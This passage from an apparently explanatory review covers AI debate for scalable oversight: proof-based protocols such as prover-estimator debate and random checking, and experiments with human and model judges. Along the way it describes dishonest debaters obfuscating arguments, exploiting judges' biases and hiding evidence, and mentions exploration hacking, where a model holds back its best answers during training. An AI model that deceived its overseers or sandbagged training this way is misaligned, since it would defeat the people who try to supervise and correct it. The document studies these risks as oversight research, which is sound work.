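This protocol works quite well for a long contract. If the contract has 1,000 clauses, Alice writes 1,000 explanations, Bob checks them all and the lawyer rules on one. The protocol works less well for a large piece of software, because Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any possible criticism. If the argument branches into *q* sub-claims at each of *d* levels, the debaters must handle about *qᵈ* claims at the bottom, or ten billion if *q* and *d* are both ten. The protocol avoids obfuscation by making the debaters work through the whole argument, so it loses debate's original advantage of following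 only a short path through it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, restores the short path by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the error, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
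2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. The program works out what these imply for the main claim. If they don't fit Bob's earlier probability, Alice gains points for having predicted the direction of the mismatch and loses points for having got it wrong.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim.
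6. At the bottom level, a human rules on the claim, and the program scores Bob's last probability against the ruling.

Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob can say that her conclusion is false and that each sub-claim is 90% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, because exactly one of the ten is false. Alice must then pick a sub-claim and bet against his 90%. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed. Either way she gains nothing on average, even though Bob cannot refute her argument.

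The protocol is well suited to text-only access because the probabilities are moves in the game. Bob writes "90%" and the program scores it, so nobody has to read a probability from inside the model. For experiments, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests either sampling the model repeatedly or using token probabilities. At the bottom level, the program also asks Alice for her evidence without showing her the rest of the debate, which takes only a fresh request. Stating the probabilities in full is more awkward. Bob needs one for every combination of true and false sub-claims (1,024 for ten sub-claims), because the overall conclusion may depend on which of them fail together.

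The weakness appears when Alice is honest. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob falsely says the conclusion fails and again gives each sub-claim 90%. Alice knows the right figure is 100%, so she bets that 90% is too low. She wins, but gains only 0.1 even though Bob was completely wrong about the conclusion. With three such levels, Bob could spread his error across a thousand claims at the bottom, each off by only 0.001.

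The main theorem therefore applies only to stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An argument that depends on all ten of its sub-claims has ρ = 10, but ρ can be much smaller if many separate pieces of evidence support the conclusion. Under the theorem, an honest Alice with a stable argument of depth *d* earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she answers only a fraction of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her average reward to about that fraction of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Alice therefore earns more by being honest, but with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is only 1/256.

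Bob's half of the guarantee holds even when the argument is unstable, so the protocol errs on the safe side. It won't reward an obfuscated falsehood, but it may reject an equally fragile true argument. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but said it should not much change anyone's view of the obfuscation problem. The original difficulty was to tell fragile true arguments from obfuscated false ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that.

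The theorem also places heavy demands on Bob. His strategy can use Alice's abilities as building blocks, and the paper describes his effort as comparable to hers, but the bound on that effort contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this need for extra computing power among the open problems it wants researchers to solve. The proof also shows that a good strategy for Bob exists without providing a practical way to find it. The procedure that builds the strategy requires the right answers at every step, and a debate would be unnecessary if those were already known.

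The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of one sub-claim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the proof by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead. They became co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026, and their work on stability led to a simpler protocol.

### Checking robust arguments at random

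In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Alice states which sub-claims are true, and Bob either objects that her argument is too fragile or picks one sub-claim to examine. The protocol doesn't use probabilities.

Suppose a research model generates the claim that most of the 99 published papers on a question support a certain statistical assumption. Alice says that 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, and Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without knowing any statistics, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over one in four, of finding one she is wrong about.

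If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one error overturns the majority, and a random check might find that error only one time in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once, even if she was telling the truth.

To apply this to rules other than majority, the protocol measures how fragile an argument is by its fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, because any set of errors that overturns the majority must include at least 17 of them, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob then picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights.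 If the errors overturn the conclusion, his chance of picking one is at least 1/ρ. This measure is the same as the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

When Bob picks a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend it with another set of sub-claims, and he picks again. At the last level, a human judges a single claim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another false sub-claim at each of *d* levels, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table applies this bound to three levels of 99 sub-claims, where checking everything would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 claims.

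| Alice's argument at each level | Fewest errors if the conclusion is false | Chance that one pick finds an error | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 17 of 66 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 of 50 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 1 of 99 | 1% | 99 | 970,299 |

A single debate about the robust argument would have only about a 1 in 59 chance of catching a false answer. Repeating the debate 174 times would raise that chance to at least 95%, and would still take thousands of times less work than checking every claim. When the conclusion depends on all 99 sub-claims, random checking saves no work.

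This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee, since it works on each individual question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Its equilibrium is simpler too, because each debater has an honest strategy that is best whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob's best response may depend on it in complicated ways, so the paper advises updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

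However, Bob no longer uses any knowledge of the subject, and for a rule such as majority, a short program could do his job. The method looks more like a random audit than a contest between two experts. Its designers ask whether a protocol could do better by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

A protocol that only queries human judgement can't do better without such extra help. To see why, suppose a checker will look at just one of the 66 papers. In one world, all 66 support the assumption. In another, the 17 that the checker is least likely to choose don't support it. The checker's chance of picking one of those 17 is at most 17/66, and if it picks any other paper, both worlds look the same. Over *d* levels, *m* queries can tell such worlds apart with probability at most *m*/ρᵈ. A checker that is right at least 95% of the time therefore needs at least 0.9ρᵈ queries,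 or 53 in the three-level example. This holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

The lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the lawyer answers only one question but Bob checks everything. It limits how much work the debaters can avoid but implies little about how much of the lawyer's time they must use. If Bob could predict the lawyer reliably, he could run all 174 checks himself and bring the lawyer only a claim that failed.

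The most fragile arguments may need other tools. A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so checking steps at random is of little use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having debaters write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and saving debate for claims that need human judgement. A contract is harder to divide this way, because one bad clause can ruin it and only a lawyer can say whether a clause is bad. In that case, it may be best to write out the whole argument.

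### What the proofs take for granted

These proofs all assume that the oracle answers correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and repeating a debate gives them more chances to make one. Suppose a lawyer answers the final question in all 174 debates and wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently each time. An honest Alice would then have an 83% chance of losing at least once. The company could allow her a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might be caught in only 1.7% of debates, and it would take many more debates to distinguish that rate from the lawyer's 1% error rate. Having Bob screen the claims first would help, since the lawyer would then make far fewer rulings.

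Systematic mistakes are worse, because more debates won't average them out. If a lawyer always overestimates how much a certain phrase protects, Alice can steer every debate towards clauses that contain it. AISI asks whether an estimator could block questions that exploit such biases, which is still an open problem.

The proofs also require that Alice can break the question into parts that she can answer herself, and that the parts eventually become simple enough for a person to judge. The judge must also agree on how the answers combine. For example, counting papers is a bad way to settle a statistical question if the papers all copied the same mistake. An expert who knows an answer from long experience may not be able to give such an argument, and the same may be true of a model.

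Finally, the guarantees that the honest side will win assume that it plays well. The debaters have to find the winning strategies during training, and they might not. AISI warns about exploration hacking, in which a model holds back its best answers so that training never reinforces them. People with text-only access can't train the debaters, so they have to rely on whatever skill and honesty the models already have.

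The October 2026 protocol depends least on training the debaters. Its protection against false answers holds for any strategy Alice might use, including that of a model nobody has trained to debate. Someone with text-only access could get this protection in full by having a program play Bob and putting the final questions to a reliable judge. But an untrained Alice may know the right answer and still lose because she can't find a robust argument for it.

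## Experiments with human judges

Proofs about debate assume a judge who answers correctly. Experiments with people test how far real judges fall short of that. A researcher picks questions with known answers, hides the answers from the judges, and measures whether the judges are right more often after a debate than before it, with no help, or after a consultancy.

Nearly all of the experiments with human judges can be run with text-only access to the models, because the judge only reads what the debaters write. But the debaters in these experiments are people or prompted models, and a model trained to win might defend a falsehood much better than they do.

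### From no effect to a clear gain

The first studies found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. Workers chose correctly more often when they also saw short passages the writers had picked as evidence, but adding the writers' arguments didn't help further.

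Those arguments did not include rebuttals, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added them. It gave judges up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and rebuttals. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

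In both studies the judges could search the story themselves, which may explain why the arguments added so little. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters could read the story. They were mostly students from New York University's debate team, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04, meaning a gap this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods worked equally well). The study had no separate group of judges working without help, but in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, close to a guess.

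When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges reaching 78% accuracy after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was a weak debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at misleading judges as a consultant, which made an opposing debater less useful. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

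A few months later, Khan and colleagues found a clear gain from debate with models as the debaters. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters submitted the most persuasive of 16 sampled arguments each time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Having one adviser thus accounts for roughly 18 of the 28 points gained, and adding an opponent for the other ten. The split is rough because the 60% came from a separate set of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

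Khan and colleagues also read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. After debates, the most common problem was poor quotations chosen by the honest debater, which appeared in 67% of the errors. In 74% of the errors after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. More capable models should choose poor quotations less often and, as consultants, hide evidence more successfully, although they would also be better at defending the wrong side of a debate.

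The judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A company could use debate for these easier cases and send the rest to an expert.

### Judges with strong opinions

Michael and colleagues noted that they had not tested judges with strong existing views, which few people have about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking viruses. Each judge answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant.

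Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped both groups by about seven points, but consultancy affected them differently:

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

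About half of the 15.2-point gap between debate and consultancy for mainstream judges exists because consultancy made their judgments worse, not because debate improved them.

In the results that Rahman and colleagues report for mainstream judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was that judges who began with the right answer were less often persuaded to abandon it. They abandoned it in 13% of debates, compared with 36% of consultancies. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 43% of debates and 42% of consultancies, so the opponent made almost no difference to them.

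Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were the hardest to correct. Among judges in either group who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, a third changed to the right answer after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In this experiment, the consultant defended an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right, and in 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded the same way in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its own answer, the consultant would need to be right about 70% of the time for consultancy to match debate. Many models would be right at least that often on many subjects. Debate is therefore most useful where a model is often mistaken or has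 a reason to mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025), another study of human oversight, uses open consultancy and notes that the assigned version has been criticized as a benchmark.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges averaged after hearing one consultant.

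Rahman and colleagues used climate claims as well, but gave those only to model judges. Their evidence about people comes from COVID-19 alone.

### Judges who start out wrong

In the COVID-19 study, sceptics were almost as accurate as everyone else at the start. Carro and colleagues designed their October 2026 experiment, which had 507 participants, so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief relevant to the question.

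The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each participant first picked one of two general statements, such as that people have or haven't built supersonic aircraft, and the researchers balanced the groups between those who were right and wrong. Participants then chose between two specific claims on the same topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person read only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

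There was no hidden text and no program to verify quotations. The debaters' only advantage was that they knew more about the subject, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

Four groups read debates. Two of them also discussed the question with others, but only after recording a verdict. The p-values below are corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants read | Right before | Right after | p |
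|---|---|---|---|
| A consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| A debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| A debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| A debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 19 corrected a wrong answer and 4 gave up a right one. Accuracy rose, and average confidence rose from 58 to 68 out of 100. Of the 80 people who read a consultancy, 16 improved and 18 got worse, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

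Judges who started with the wrong general belief about a topic gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Accuracy among judges who started with the right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself.

The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate, and ten points is a better guess. The main group happened to start well below 50%, which left it more room to improve, and two other groups that did the same task up to that point had smaller gains. Across the three groups, 157 of 324 people were right before the debate and 190 afterwards, a rise from 48% to 59%. This is still strong evidence of an effect, since 58 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and only 25 switched from right to wrong.

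The choice of topics may also have favoured the honest side. In all ten, the honest debater argued that scientists had achieved something or were making progress, and the dishonest debater argued that they had not. For example, the honest debater could cite Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, while its opponent had to explain it away. Debate might help less when the truth is that something has not happened, because the dishonest debater would then have the example to offer. The research team wrote the claims, and no outside experts checked them.

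Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, a judge had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who now accepts that supersonic airliners existed should find this easier. Accuracy was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. Because this result was close to the 57.6% in the main group, the team suggests that the benefit transfers. But with groups this small, the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction.

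### Models judging the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave debates on the same questions to model judges. The results were mixed, partly because the models already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy (p = 0.041). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Three small open-weight models got worse, and one of them, Gemma-3-4b, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

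To make the models more like misinformed people, the team instructed them to hold a right or wrong general belief. Under these instructions, debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001). Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards its assigned belief. When that belief was wrong, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

It is unclear how well these numbers measure judgement, because the team instructed each model to answer from its assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may simply have prioritised the first instruction. The team also planted beliefs in the small open-weight models by altering their internal activations, which was the only part of the study that needed white-box access.

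According to the paper's title, people correct their judgements through debate but weaker models do not. The evidence for the claim about models is weaker than the title suggests, since three of the models improved significantly in at least one condition. People also started near 50% accuracy, so they had far more room to improve than a model that was already right 85% of the time.

### Systematic errors and juries

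Asking several judges would remove most random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make in the same direction. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found in a study of 369 people that rhetorical style alone moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (p = 0.002).

Judges' prior beliefs are another source of systematic error. A dishonest debater can exploit them by steering the debate towards a claim that most people get wrong. Unlike an obfuscated argument, this can work even when the honest debater has found the flaw and explained it clearly, because the judge doesn't believe the explanation.

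One proposed remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury, which Geoffrey Irving suggested in 2025, according to Carro and colleagues. In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

Diversity matters because a vote strengthens whatever tendency the jurors already have. Suppose each of three jurors is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are (*p*³) or if exactly two are (3*p*²(1−*p*)), which adds up to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The jury is therefore right 65% of the time if *p* is 0.6, but only 35% of the time if *p* is 0.4. With fifteen jurors, these figures become 79% and 21%. On a claim that most people get wrong, a jury drawn from the same population is worse than a single judge. A jury helps only if the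 jurors' blind spots differ, so that most of them are right about any particular claim.

Results from voting are encouraging so far. Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy after debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether voting corrected for judges' mistakes or for honest debaters' weak arguments. The judges also had no prior opinions about the stories, so shared beliefs could do little harm.

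Carro and colleagues simulated voting juries by sorting verdicts that people had already given into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), the best result in the human half of the study. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5% (p = 0.028). Weighting the votes made two more groups correct both before and after the debate, but it didn't increase the gain from debate, which was a net 14 groups under either method.

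The weighted vote often failed to correct errors that most of a group shared. After the debate, it was right in 44% of groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86% of groups where most had started with the right one.

Real discussion helped less than hypothetical voting. People who talked in small groups for three to ten minutes were 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% accurate afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The accuracy of people who deliberated with two models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

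Model juries had a related problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in panels of seven that mixed different models and gave them different personas. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the mix of models or the personas.

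In a real decision, whoever chose the jurors would not know which of their beliefs were wrong. The jurors would also face a harder opponent than these juries did, because Carro and colleagues assigned every claim in advance. A dishonest debater that could choose its own claims would look for the ones most likely to fool the majority.

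## Experiments with weaker models as judges

In these experiments, a weaker model judges a debate between stronger models. The judge stands in for a person who has to supervise a system more capable than they are. The researcher prompts the debaters to argue but doesn't train them. The questions have known answers, so a program can count how often the judge is right. An experiment with human judges usually produces a few hundred verdicts. With a model as the judge, a researcher can collect many thousands, and can repeat the experiment with other questions, rules and pairs of models.

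These experiments need only text access to the models, but their results depend on two assumptions. The first is that a small model judging a large one is in roughly the same position as a person judging a very capable AI. The second is that a model instructed to defend a wrong answer does so about as well as a deceptive model would. Developers train their models to be honest, so today's debaters may be unusually bad at defending wrong answers.

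### Debate against direct answers

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues covered nine sets of questions, while earlier work had mostly used one, and took about five million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All of these models are now very old.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It did less well against direct answering, where the judge gets no help. On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, more accurate. But every judge was more accurate when it read the article itself than when it judged a debate.

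Debate had mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in questions on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone (*p* = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change (*p* = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. On questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (*p* = 0.11).

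Debate therefore worked well for giving judges information they lacked, but there was little evidence that it helped them reason about information they already had. Scalable oversight needs both kinds of help. For example, a lawyer reviewing a contract needs to find the relevant passages, and may still miss what a clause implies after reading it.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were partly to blame. Developers tune models to answer questions, and judging a debate is a less familiar task, so training models to judge might help. Simple changes to the prompt did not help. Showing the judge six worked examples had no significant effect, and asking it to reason before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

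### The dispute over consultancy

Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparing it with consultancy, and critics say the usual version of consultancy is too easy to beat. The consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who trusts the consultant completely is right only half the time, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that beating this baseline only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time.

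The comparison still matters because consultancy resembles the way people normally use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But the models people consult choose their own answers and are usually right more than half the time.

One reply is to let the models choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues did this by going back through their data and keeping the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have given. They compared these with debates in which one side defended the model's own answer.

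With this fairer baseline, debate was no longer more accurate overall. Open consultancy was more accurate on the questions with a hidden article, and the two methods were about equally accurate on the rest. But when the strong model had chosen the wrong answer, judges rejected it much more often after a debate than after a consultancy. They were also somewhat more likely to reject a right answer after a debate.

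As in the COVID-19 experiment, which method is more accurate depends on how often the model is wrong. Even for a reliable model, debate could be the better choice if accepting a bad contract is far worse than sending a good one back for review.

### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to measuring protocols by judge accuracy. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always accepts it. In their tests on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so an OpenTrust judge would be more than 90% accurate even though it would accept any lie the model told.

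Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The researcher runs the protocol twice on each question. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability *p*ₜ. In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability *p*f. Then:

agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*f

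The probability that the judge believes an honest model and the probability that it believes a lying one come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1 = 0, because lying works as well as honesty. Repeated verdicts are enough to estimate both probabilities.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which avoid infinite values and give a scale from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, an unaided judge scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

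The average probability the judge gave to the right answer, *p*, rose from about 81% without help to about 85% after debate, a smaller gain than the scores may suggest. These percentages are calculated from the scores, which equal 4*p* − 2 both for an unaided judge and for debates in which the two debaters speak simultaneously.

Consultancy seems to have been worse than no oversight method at all. A judge who read a single argument and couldn't reply to it scored 1.23, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because they told only the consultant that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct.

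With the agent score difference, researchers don't have to guess how often a model will lie, and that guess is the weak point of both versions of consultancy. The measure still relies on the model lying competently when prompted to. It is also an average, so a protocol could score well and still miss a rare but catastrophic lie.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky and colleagues, May 2026) tests the proposer-critic format on problems that the judge can see in full, the setting where Kenton and colleagues had found debate weakest. The judge labels each solution correct or incorrect. The problems are 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests can grade, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

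The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Working alone, the debaters solved between 61% and 74% of the problems. The judges solved between 52% and 65% of the programming tasks but only 13% and 29% of the puzzles.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1 because plain accuracy rewards a judge who approves everything. To calculate it, take the solutions that are really correct. *Recall* is the share of them that the judge labels correct. *Precision* is the share of the judge's "correct" labels that are right. The F1 score combines the two:

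F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for the incorrect solutions gives a second F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 61% of the solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 61%. Its F1 score is 0.76 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, because it identifies none of them, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

Macro-F1 was higher with debate than with open consultancy by 14.0 points (0.140) for the larger Qwen pair on programming, 14.0 for the Gemini pair and 15.7 for the Claude Opus pair. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. Debate had no significant effect for the gpt-oss pair (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2), although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than three to five points.

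*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight pairings.

| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
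| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

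Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. But the size of debate's advantage depends on the baseline, even when the consultant chooses its own answer. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after a consultancy, 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The consultant's defence had persuaded the judge to approve bad solutions, and debate only removed that harm. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, debate's lead over the answer alone was about a third of its lead over consultancy.

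In the three pairings that gained in the May paper, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions after debate than after consultancy, and rejected about as many right ones. The Opus judge was a partial exception because, when it saw only the answer, it was too quick to reject solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve, and the critic helped mainly by persuading it to accept more of the right ones.

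The gains came from having an independent check rather than a longer transcript. A single critique worked as well as a full debate. In the pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Using a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pair's score on the programming tasks and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

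Kenton et al. and Pallavi Sudhir et al. also found that extra rounds of debate made no difference. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts that long debates matter only for problems too complex to settle in a few steps. School mathematics problems can be settled in a few steps, and the judge needs to check only one counterexample to see that a program is faulty.

### Does the judge check, or copy?

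According to Elasky and colleagues, success in the May paper's pairings depended on two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was clearly higher than that of the judge who saw only the answer. It was slightly lower for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair. A more obvious predictor, whether the strong model is better at checking solutions than at producing them, failed because this was true in every pairing. That strength doesn't help a judge who can check the solutions just as well.

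To find out whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and counted how many included the judge's own working. In the successful pairings, the share was between 91% and 100% after a critique or a debate. The gpt-oss judge did its own working in 67% to 82% of verdicts when it saw only the proposer's output. When it also saw a critic's output, the share fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had written.

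A simpler explanation is that the judges in both groups mostly copied the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall dropped similarly, from 0.903 to 0.564. Part of each drop is probably because the problems critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues themselves wrote in June that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic's verdicts, despite instructions to check the solution independently.

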